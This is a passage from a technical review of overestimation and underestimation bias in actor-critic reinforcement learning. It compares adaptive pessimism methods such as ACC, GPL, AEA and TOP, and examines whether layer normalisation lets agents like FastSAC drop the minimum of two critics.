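| Ant | 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
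| Walker2d | 2 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 0.125 | Not tested |
| Hopper | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

HalfCheetah needed the least pessimism and Hopper the most in every case, although the methods measure spread differently. When β increased from 0 to 0.5, STAC's score fell from 14,490 to 7,603 on HalfCheetah and rose from 1,132 to 3,364 on Hopper. This may also be because HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, but no study changed the ending condition alone.

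The next table compares the methods.

| Method | Next-state value in the target | Setting | Evidence on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDQ | Minimum of M random critics out of N | M and N, fixed at 2 and 10 | Normalised bias on four tasks; larger M lowers it on Ant |
| TQC | Pooled atoms without the largest | Atoms dropped, tuned per task | Toy problem only |
| SD3 | Softmax over nearby actions of the minimum | κ, mainly by grid search | Smaller than TD3's on Hopper and Walker2d |
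| Triplet critics | min(max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂), Q̄₃) | None | About half of TD3's, or negligible, on six tasks |
| DARC | Blend of the minima for two actors' actions | ν, mainly by grid search | Less negative than TD3's on Walker2d for ν = 0 |
| DADC, DASC, SASC | Blend of a minimum with a second estimate | v, tuned per task | Rises as v falls; not always smaller than TD3's |
| MAC | Blend of one critic with a low expectile | ω, fixed at 0.13 | Target values only, no rollouts |
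| STAC | Mean minus β standard deviations | β, tuned per task | More negative as β rises |

There is fairly strong evidence that these settings change the bias, particularly from studies that varied one setting and compared the critics with rollouts, but much weaker evidence for any particular value. Researchers picked the values that gave the best returns, and those values also compensate for exploration, network size and other features of the algorithm. In the November 2025 study, the tuned variants still underestimated on all four tasks, so the best return did not coincide with zero bias. Tuning also takes extra training runs on each task and gives a method an advantage over a baseline with default settings.

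A fixed setting also cannot adjust when the bias changes during training. TD3's critics tended to overestimate early and underestimate later, so a correction that suits the first part of a run may be too strong for the rest. Other methods therefore adapt the amount of pessimism as the agent learns.

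## Can the degree of pessimism be adjusted during training?

Several methods adjust the degree of pessimism during training, and they often do about as well as the best fixed setting without a separate search for it. Some compare the critics' estimates with observed returns, some use the critics' own training errors, and one uses only the change in the agent's score. Two studies of SAC-based agents report an average bias much closer to zero. But a smaller average bias did not always come with higher returns, and on some tasks returns were lower.

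### Calibrating truncation against recent returns

Dorka and colleagues apply their method, Adaptively Calibrated Critics (ACC), to TQC, which lowers its targets by dropping the highest atoms of the predicted returns. ACC adjusts d, the number of atoms dropped per critic, between 0 and 5. It starts at 2.5 and leaves d alone for the first 25,000 environment steps. After that, the cycle is:

1. The agent plays with its current policy, and the code stores the discounted return that followed each state-action pair.
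2. When an episode ends and at least 1,000 steps have passed since the last change, the code averages (estimate − return) over the stored pairs. Call this gap G.
3. It divides G by A, a moving average of the absolute size of recent gaps, and updates d ← d + 0.1 × G/A.
4. It removes the oldest episodes until at most 5,000 pairs remain.
5. Later critic updates drop 5d of the 125 pooled atoms, rounded to a whole number.

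Suppose d is 3.0, A is 5, the estimates average 480 and the returns average 490. Then G is −10 and d falls by 0.2, so TQC drops 14 atoms instead of 15 and its targets rise slightly. If the estimates were higher than the returns, d would rise instead.

The text includes the absolute value in step 3, but the pseudocode omits it. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would drop more atoms when the critics persistently underestimate. As in any measurement of SAC's bias, the returns need to include entropy, and state-action pairs near a time limit should be left out.

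### Why noisy returns are good enough

ACC uses the noisy returns only to set one parameter. It trains the critics on one-step targets, which vary much less.

Averaging removes much of the noise. In the earlier example, where single returns have a standard deviation of 30, one episode estimates the mean bias to within about 13. Five episodes, roughly what ACC stores, estimate it to within about 6, still too imprecise to detect a bias of −3. But d moves in small steps, so random errors in opposite directions largely cancel, while a persistent bias keeps moving d the same way. Over 100 episodes, the noise in the average gap falls to about 1.3.

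The changes to d cannot be too small, because the bias builds up over thousands of updates. If G/A stays near −1, d falls from 2.5 to 0 in about 25 changes, or 25,000 steps. Dorka and colleagues found that d fluctuated within a run but followed a similar trend across runs of the same task.

They also prove that a version of the method with a separate setting for each state-action pair is unbiased. The proof assumes that returns are symmetric around the true value and that this value lies midway between the lowest and highest estimates the setting can produce. The result does not hold for skewed returns. Suppose a robot gets a return of 320 when it falls, which happens 10% of the time, and 520 otherwise, so the true value is 500. If the estimates can only range from 450 to 550, the method gives 450 after a fall and 520 otherwise, which averages 513. The practical algorithm compares averages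 over many pairs, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

On six Gym tasks with ten runs each, ACC matched the best of three fixed truncation settings for each task (dropping 0, 2 or 5 atoms per critic). The best overall fixed setting, 2, did clearly worse on two tasks. Averaged over the six tasks, ACC's critics also had a smaller absolute error relative to observed returns. An absolute error does not show whether the critics overestimated or underestimated.

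ACC also improved TD3, where it set the blend between each critic's own estimate and the minimum of the two critics' estimates. When Dorka and colleagues raised the number of critic updates per step from one to four, ACC improved on every task, while SAC and TD3 improved on some and got worse on others.

### A longer horizon gives a clearer signal

Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues independently developed nearly the same idea in *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method estimates the return by summing k observed rewards and adding the critic's discounted estimate at the end of those k steps. It raises or lowers the correction by a fixed amount, depending only on the sign of the measured bias. For TQC, it uses k = 500 and changes the number of dropped atoms by one every 50,000 steps.

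The choice of k determines how much of the bias is visible. If the critic has the same bias b in every state, the k-step estimate contains γᵏb of it, so the measured difference is

b(1 − γᵏ)

At γ = 0.99, a horizon of k = 500 captures 99.3% of the bias, but k = 1 captures only 1%. In the experiments, k = 1 failed to control the bias and lowered returns considerably, while the longer horizons performed similarly. On tasks with time limits, a long horizon skews the data toward early states, because the method discards pairs without enough later rewards.

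The adaptive version of TQC kept its average bias close to zero on the MuJoCo tasks shown, over four runs. Its returns were similar to those of the second-best of six fixed settings. Kuznetsov and colleagues estimate that a grid search would need two to more than six full training runs, depending on the task, to match one adaptive run. Their printed formula for returns leaves out entropy, so the near-zero bias they measured may be wrong.

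### Learning the penalty from training errors

Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL) does not need complete episodes. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, replace SAC's minimum with a penalty on the average gap between pairs of critics:

next-state value = mean of the critics − w × average of |Qᵢ − Qⱼ|

The weight w is β in the paper. With two critics, w = 0.5 gives exactly the minimum. If the critics estimate 50, 48 and 43, the gaps are 2, 7 and 5, so w = 0.5 lowers the mean from 47 to 44.7. For independent Gaussian errors, the average gap is 1.13σ however many critics there are, so w has the same expected effect in a larger group. (The paper's appendix gives 0.64σ because of a slip in the formula, but the conclusion still holds.)

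GPL adjusts w with the temporal-difference errors that the critics already compute:

w ← w + η × average of (y − Q(s, a))

Here y is the training target and η is a step size. The weight w rises when targets are higher than estimates on average, which makes the targets more pessimistic, and falls when they are lower. Cetin and Celiktutan call this dual TD-learning because w acts as a dual variable, a weight adjusted until a constraint is met, here zero average target bias.

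The rule compares Q(s, a), the estimate for a stored action, with a target that uses a new action from the current actor. The actor can exploit the critics' current errors when it chooses the new action, whereas the stored action was not chosen that way. If the critics are accurate on stored actions, a target that is too high on average suggests that the actor has exploited their errors.

### Bias the critics have already learned

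The method's weakness is that it assumes the critics are accurate on stored actions. In the earlier example task with independent critics, taking the minimum eventually makes the critics 56 too low. By then their estimates match their targets, so the average error is zero and the update doesn't change w.

A second problem appears when the penalty is removed. Suppose w is zero but the critics are still 50 too low everywhere. The target is then 49.5 too low, so it is 0.5 higher than the estimate. GPL treats this difference as overestimation and increases the penalty, although the estimates need to rise. A policy that keeps improving can have the same effect, because the targets rise before the estimates do.

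Kuznetsov and colleagues describe GPL as the k = 1 case of their method, but the two printed updates move in opposite directions. When the target is above the estimate, theirs reduces pessimism and GPL's increases it. Their update treats the target as the reference, while GPL's treats the estimate as the reference, and a one-step error alone cannot show which of the two is wrong. GPL's signal is therefore useful for bias that is just appearing, but weak or misleading for bias that the critics have already learned.

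In the 2023 version of the paper, Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that initial bias can leak into the critics, but argue that the difference between stored and newly chosen actions should still adjust w to counter new errors. Their measurements support this. They compared GPL with fixed settings of no penalty and w = 0.5, using four critics and 20 updates per environment step, and removed SAC's entropy terms from the critics' estimates before comparing them with returns. The fixed settings' bias varied across tasks, stages of training and random seeds, while GPL's stayed much closer to zero and fluctuated less.

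Returns rose as well. The table shows average returns after 100,000 steps, over five runs.

| Task | SAC, 20 updates per step | REDQ | GPL with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,694 | 3,007 | 3,386 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,822 | 5,625 | 9,685 |
| Walker2d | 2,101 | 1,937 | 3,662 |
| Ant | 482 | 3,160 | 4,933 |
| Humanoid | 493 | 1,460 | 5,155 |

GPL used ten critics with a different network design, but the design alone made little difference. Holding w constant brought the returns much closer to REDQ's, so the adaptive penalty appears to explain much of GPL's gain.

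The learned weights in the best runs averaged 0.34 on Walker2d, 0.53 on Ant and 0.86 on Humanoid. GPL was therefore less pessimistic than the minimum on Walker2d but applied about 1.7 times the minimum's penalty on Humanoid. Fixing the weight w at these values nearly matched the adaptive version on Walker2d and Humanoid, which suggests that finding the right level for the task mattered more there than changing it over time. The weight changed slowly, and runs that started far from the right range seldom settled within the experiment.

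The critics may also have small errors on stored data because they have overfitted it. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) therefore uses a small held-out buffer to choose the level of pessimism that minimises the error of the critics' targets.

### A majority vote over a batch

*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (AEA; Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure of critic disagreement as GPL, the average gap between critics, but adjusts the critics' targets and the actor's objective separately. AEA adds κ̄ times the gap to the critics' mean for the targets, and κ times the gap for the actor. Negative values are pessimistic, and with two critics κ̄ = −0.5 gives the minimum of their estimates.

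After each environment step, κ̄ moves by the average sign of (estimate − target) over the batch, so a few large errors cannot dominate the update. The result can differ from GPL's, however. Suppose 60% of targets are 1 below the estimate and 40% are 10 above it. AEA makes the targets more optimistic because most of them are below the estimate, while GPL makes them more pessimistic because the average target is 3.4 above it.

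Werge and colleagues prove that the targets become unbiased under several assumptions, including very wide networks, symmetric errors, and a κ̄ within a stability limit. From their definition, that limit works out to about 0.005 for two critics and 0.009 for ten at γ = 0.99. Taking the minimum of two critics corresponds to a κ̄ about 100 times the limit, so the theorem covers only very small corrections.

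In experiments with ten critics, 20 updates per step and 300,000 environment steps, AEA had higher average returns than REDQ on 10 of 14 tasks, over ten runs each. Some differences were small, but on hopper-stand AEA scored 935 and REDQ 109. With two critics and one update per step, AEA performed about as well as existing methods. The critics' targets generally became pessimistic, while the actor's objective stayed neutral or became optimistic. The main results do not compare the critics' estimates with returns from rollouts, so they do not show whether the bias fell.

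### Choosing pessimism by the agent's score

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) introduces TOP, a method that adjusts the level of pessimism without estimating bias. TOP treats the choice of level as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes only that option's reward. The two options are to use the critics' mean (β = 0 in this report's units) or to subtract a penalty from it (β = 1.41), which is more pessimistic than SAC's minimum.

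At the start of each episode, TOP draws an option with probability proportional to exp(wᵢ), where wᵢ is that option's score. It trains the critics and the actor with that option throughout the episode. TOP then subtracts the previous episode's return from this episode's return, multiplies the difference by a step size, divides it by the probability of the chosen option, and adds the result to that option's score.

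TOP's feedback on its level of optimism is indirect. If the return rises from 3,000 to 3,200 during an optimistic episode, TOP attributes the gain to optimism, although earlier updates or luck may explain it. TOP also gets only one signal per episode, which makes it hard to choose among many levels.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested TOP with TD3 on seven MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs of a million steps on each. TOP also has each critic predict a distribution of returns, so the table shows the effect of that change separately from the effect of the bandit.

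| Task | TD3 | Bandit only | Distributional critics only | Both (TOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 12,477 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 6,096 | 5,642 | 6,336 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,832 | 4,560 | 5,111 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,458 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,445 | 5,003 | 5,899 |

The bandit helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant. In a separate test, TOP matched an always-optimistic version on HalfCheetah and an always-pessimistic one on Hopper. Its preference also changed during training, becoming more pessimistic on Ant until about halfway and then more optimistic.

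On Humanoid, TOP became more optimistic over time, while GPL learned its strongest penalty. The replay ratio is a plausible reason for the difference. When Cetin and Celiktutan put TOP's bandit into their own algorithm, with 20 updates per step, the bandit quickly settled on the pessimistic option on Humanoid because the optimistic one was unstable. That version matched GPL on Humanoid but did much worse on Walker2d and Ant. Cetin and Celiktutan developed GPL, but Nauman and colleagues provide an independent comparison.

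### When the average bias is the wrong target

Kuznetsov and colleagues found two cases where their adaptive method reduced the bias but lowered returns. On Walker2d, they applied it to WD3, a version of TD3 whose targets blend the minimum and the mean of two critics. The adaptive version had less bias than three fixed blends but considerably lower returns. In the game Pixelcopter, taking the minimum over more critics gave a larger bias and better scores.

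They attribute these failures to using one correction for every state. For example, suppose the mean of the two critics' estimates is 10 too high in state A and 2 too high in state B, and the agent visits both equally often. If we ignore bootstrapping, the method chooses the weight w that makes the average bias zero.

| Gap between critics in A | Gap in B | w | Remaining bias in A | Remaining bias in B |
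|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | +4 | −4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | +8 | −8 |

The average bias is zero in every row. In the second row, however, A's estimated value relative to B's is still 8 too high, as it was before the correction, and in the third row this error doubles to 16. A single weight can correct the relative values only if the critics disagree more where their estimates are more inflated.

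The states used for calibration matter too. In the earlier example, the critics' estimates were 5 too low in states the current policy visits and 15 too high in states only older policies reached. Calibrating on recent episodes would reduce the pessimism, but it would also worsen the overestimation in the states only older policies reached, which SAC still trains on.

Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest learning a separate correction for each state, but warn that this may be as hard as learning the action values. Gao and colleagues instead train the critics with less weight on state-action pairs where the critics' uncertainty is high. This limits the influence of unreliable targets without measuring the bias in each state, but it depends on the uncertainty being high where the errors are large.

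## Can the minimum be dropped when critics are normalised?

The minimum can be dropped on some tasks. When the critics use layer normalisation, agents that average their two critics have earned higher returns than agents that take the minimum, in simulated manipulation and on a humanoid walking task. The minimum still helps on other tasks, and most 2026 algorithms with large critics keep it. Most of the evidence for dropping it consists of returns alone, so we cannot tell from it whether underestimation was the problem.

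### How normalisation limits runaway values

For each input to a network, layer normalisation takes the outputs of one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a layer outputs 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the normalised outputs are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If an unfamiliar action made all four outputs ten times larger, the normalised outputs would be the same.

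For a layer with d outputs, the squares of the normalised outputs always add up to d. This puts a ceiling on the critic's estimate. The last step of a critic multiplies its final features by a list of weights w, sums the results and adds a constant b₀. If the features come from layer normalisation followed by ReLU, an activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, then

|Q(s, a) − b₀| ≤ ‖w‖√d

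where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With 256 features and ‖w‖ = 5, the estimate stays within 80 of b₀ for every state and action. (Most versions also learn a scale and a shift for each feature, which change the limit but do not remove it.)

SAC's targets evaluate the critics at actions the current policy proposes, many of which are not in the replay buffer. Without normalisation, nothing limits the critics' estimates for those actions. Normalisation sets an upper bound on the estimates, which keeps the errors from growing along with the values.

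Taking the minimum protects against a slightly different problem. The table uses a made-up action whose true value is 50, with b₀ = 0 and the limit of 80 from the example above.

| Critics | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation, one goes wrong | 5,000 | 60 | 60 | 2,530 |
| No normalisation, both go wrong | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Normalised, one goes wrong | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
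| Normalised, both go wrong | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Normalisation reduces the worst-case error even when both critics make the same mistake, which taking the minimum cannot remove. The minimum therefore has less left to correct. Normalisation does not make the critics accurate, since an estimate of 80 is still 30 too high.

The argument for dropping the minimum is that it lowers the target everywhere, even where both critics are nearly correct. But this reduction, measured from the critics' average, is half the gap between them, so it also shrinks if normalised critics disagree less. The theory does not determine which effect is larger.

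The ceiling can also rise, because training can make w longer. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by the most that the matrix can stretch any input, so the layer cannot magnify differences between inputs. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a version of SAC with large networks, instead rescales every weight vector to length 1 after each update.

### Bounded activations and divergence

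*CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019) tested normalisation on DDPG, which has one critic and therefore no minimum. Without target networks, DDPG failed to learn any of four simulated locomotion tasks. With layer normalisation, it trained stably without target networks but scored lower on average than with them. In training on a fixed set of a million transitions, subtracting the average of the critic's features was enough to keep the values stable. Some of the benefit may therefore come from centring the features rather than from the ceiling.

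*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) tested SAC without target networks, keeping the minimum and varying the critics' activation functions. Versions with unbounded activations such as ReLU were highly unstable on most tasks, but those with bounded activations such as tanh, or with ReLU and layer normalisation, did not diverge. All of them used the minimum, so it cannot explain the difference in stability. This fits Hussing and colleagues' finding that fixing the length of the critic's features stopped a divergence that the minimum had not prevented. However, the experiment was small, and removing the target networks makes training harsher than it normally is for SAC.

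Normalisation does not always stop value estimates from exploding. The full CrossQ algorithm uses batch normalisation, which computes each feature's mean and standard deviation over a batch, not over the layer. On Humanoid, two of its ten runs never learned and their value estimates exploded, despite the normalisation and the minimum. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) also found CrossQ brittle on the DeepMind Control tasks, and stabilised it by normalising the weights as well.

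### Sixty-four versions of SAC

The broadest comparison comes from Nauman and colleagues, who combined techniques from three groups, using at most one from each:

- **Critic methods:** the minimum of two critics, TOP or GPL (the two methods that tune pessimism during training), or none.
- **Network methods:** layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, weight decay (which pulls all weights towards zero), or none.
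- **Plasticity methods,** which aim to keep the network able to learn: resetting all its weights at intervals, a modified ReLU, an optimiser that seeks flatter minima, or none.

With four options in each group, there are 64 agents. They trained each one on 14 tasks at replay ratios of 2 and 16, with ten seeds, for a total of 17,920 runs. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, including two in which a simulated dog has to trot or run. The other seven came from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. They applied the network methods only to the critics, which were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

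Agents with no critic method generally did better on both benchmarks, particularly when they used a technique from another group. GPL was the least robust of the critic methods. Its original results used ten critics and a different network design, so its weak results in a small standard network may not reflect how well it can perform. TOP was the exception among the critic methods and worked well on DeepMind Control. In this study TOP switched between the mean and the minimum, so it could stop using the minimum depending on the returns.

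Layer and spectral normalisation also reduced overestimation more than the critic methods, which are designed for that purpose. The figures are averages over the middle half of the runs and the last ten evaluations, so a few diverged runs cannot have produced the result. Resetting the weights was also very effective. A technique can therefore greatly change the critics' bias without changing how the target combines them.

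The benefits depended heavily on the task:

- **Dog tasks:** layer normalisation was essential. With layer normalisation and resets in place, the choice of critic method hardly mattered. In longer runs of four million steps, the best agents came close to a method that learns a model of the environment, on tasks where SAC-type agents had previously failed.
- **Other DeepMind Control tasks:** layer normalisation was among the four best techniques.
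- **MetaWorld:** layer normalisation did very poorly. Spectral normalisation was the better choice, especially at a replay ratio of 16.

Nauman and colleagues conclude that clipped double Q-learning is effective on DeepMind Control locomotion but significantly lowers performance on MetaWorld manipulation. However, it also lowered performance on two of the locomotion tasks, quadruped-run and hopper-hop. Other techniques made up for the loss on quadruped-run, but neither resets nor layer normalisation did so on hopper-hop, which matches the earlier results on that task.

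When Nauman and colleagues added layer normalisation to an agent that learns from pixels, its score rose from 75 to 116 on hopper-hop but fell from 173 to 88 on acrobot-swingup. They used a replay ratio of 1 and three seeds.

### Bias and returns across all the runs

Nauman and colleagues also used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, to examine which measurements go together with high returns. For bias and return, it is −1 if ranking the runs by bias gives the exact reverse of ranking them by return, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

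Overestimation had the strongest correlation with returns on both benchmarks, and runs that overestimated more tended to score lower. Overestimation was highest on the dog tasks, but there the size of the critic's gradients correlated more strongly with returns. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation predicts performance only once more basic problems in training the network have been solved.

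I would not read these correlations as effects of bias, because they pool runs with different techniques and both replay ratios.

 

A replay ratio of 16 may raise the bias and also harm learning in other ways, such as by causing overfitting. Resets reduce overestimation, but they also restore the network's ability to learn. Either would produce a negative correlation between bias and performance even if bias did not affect performance.

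A rank correlation also misses relationships that change direction. If five runs have biases of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 and returns of 100, 300, 500, 300 and 100, the less biased runs have higher returns, but the correlation between bias and return is zero. A negative correlation therefore mostly reflects runs that overestimated badly and did badly, and gives little information about moderate underestimation.

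The scatter plots in the paper's appendix are more informative on that point because they show the sign of the bias. In most MetaWorld tasks, the successful runs formed two clusters, one with positive bias and one with negative bias of similar size. Agents that underestimated could therefore still do well on the benchmark where clipped double Q-learning hurt performance most. On DeepMind Control, far more of the runs overestimated.

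### FastTD3 and FastSAC

Two papers from an overlapping group of robotics researchers reached opposite conclusions about the minimum within seven months. In *FastTD3* (May 2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained a version of TD3 for humanoid robots using many parallel simulations and batches of 32,768 transitions. Their critics had no layer normalisation, and the minimum generally did better than the average across a range of tasks. They advise tuning the choice for each task.

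FastTD3 uses categorical critics, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns, so their estimates cannot leave the range of that list. The minimum still helped, which suggests that bounding the estimates is not enough to make it unnecessary, at least if the range is wide enough to allow large errors.

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (December 2025) added layer normalisation, which they found stabilised performance on high-dimensional tasks. They now report that averaging the critics beat taking the minimum for both FastTD3 and FastSAC, the version of SAC built on the same recipe. They plot this comparison only for FastSAC on one task, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid walks over rough terrain, and the plot shows rewards rather than the critics' bias.

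Together, the two papers are consistent with the idea that layer normalisation determines whether the minimum is worth keeping. But the December recipe also changed the weight decay, the exploration settings and the robots' action limits, so the papers do not isolate the effect of normalisation.

Compounding should also be weaker in this setting. The December paper recommends γ = 0.97 for walking tasks, which gives a compounding factor of 32 instead of the 99 at γ = 0.99. The same shift in each target would therefore build up to only a third of the bias. If the minimum still hurts performance that much there, accumulated underestimation is a less obvious explanation than at γ = 0.99.

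### What the newer algorithms use

Kim and colleagues' FlashSAC has 2.5 million weights per network, compared with a few hundred thousand in standard SAC, and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions. It combines batch normalisation, a final rescaling of the features, unit-length weights and a categorical critic whose values stay between −5 and 5 after reward scaling. Kim and colleagues describe the minimum as part of the SAC they build on and list no change to it. On four tasks, adding these components one at a time limited the sizes of the weights, features and gradients and improved performance. Kim and colleagues group FlashSAC with BRO and SimBa-V2, two other algorithms with large critics, as methods that bound these sizes.

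Two unrelated papers from 2026 share the name FastDSAC, and both keep the minimum in the critics' target. In *FastDSAC*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) use critics that output a Gaussian distribution of returns. They apply layer normalisation only on HumanoidBench, where the robot has 61 action dimensions, and leave it out on two suites with fewer than 30. They base their claim that these critics are more accurate than categorical ones on higher returns on nine tasks.

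*FastDSAC* (Lu, Dun and colleagues, 2026) takes the minimum in the actor's objective as well. It also limits how far the next action in the target can be from the policy's mean, which makes unfamiliar actions less likely there. In its experiments on four humanoid walking tasks, FastSAC improved very quickly, then became less stable and finished with lower returns. Averaging the critics does not fully explain such instability, because the original FastSAC of May 2025 was also unstable, and the December recipe lists disabling the minimum among the changes that improved it.

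| Algorithm | Next-state value | Main stabiliser of the critics | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossQ (Bhatt and colleagues) | Minimum | Batch normalisation | Returns and normalised bias |
| FastTD3 (Seo and colleagues, May 2025) | Usually the minimum | Large, varied batches | Returns |
| FastSAC (Seo and colleagues, December 2025) | Mean | Layer normalisation | Rewards |
| FlashSAC (Kim and colleagues) | Minimum, as in SAC | Batch, feature and weight normalisation | Returns, sizes of weights and gradients |
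| FastDSAC (Xue and colleagues) | Minimum | Gaussian critics, layer normalisation on the largest tasks | Returns |
| FastDSAC (Lu and colleagues) | Minimum | Limited target actions | Returns |

CrossQ is the only algorithm in the table whose bias has been measured against rollouts. Bhatt and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' protocol on six MuJoCo tasks. CrossQ's bias was smaller than SAC's and generally larger than REDQ's, but CrossQ matched or beat REDQ's returns with one update per step instead of 20. They found no straightforward link between bias and performance.

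### Higher returns do not identify the cause

Averaging the two critics instead of taking their minimum makes the targets less noisy as well as higher. If the critics' errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the mean of the two has a standard deviation of 0.71σ and the minimum 0.83σ. At a correlation of 0.9 the two standard deviations are almost equal, so the difference in noise probably matters little in SAC, but nobody has reported the correlation for normalised critics.

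Taking the minimum lowers an action's estimated value more when the critics disagree more about it. Averaging also removes this penalty, which makes the agent more likely to try such actions. This could improve returns even if the average bias were already zero.

Nauman and colleagues measured bias in agents with and without the minimum, which the humanoid papers did not do. Their results do not point to underestimation. Less overestimation was associated with higher returns, and successful MetaWorld agents were as likely to underestimate action values as to overestimate them.

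A direct test would add half the gap between the critics, averaged over the batch, to the minimum. The target would then have the same batch average as the mean of the critics, but the penalty would still vary between samples, as it does with the minimum. If this agent matched the one that averages the critics, low target values would probably explain the difference between averaging and taking the minimum. If it did no better than the agent using the ordinary minimum, something else would be the cause.

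FastSAC would be convenient for this test. Its target entropy for walking tasks is zero, so the entropy terms nearly cancel on average, and returns that count only rewards would be close to the right reference. At γ = 0.97, the first 150 or so steps of a rollout account for 99% of the discounted weight, and FastSAC already simulates thousands of robots in parallel.
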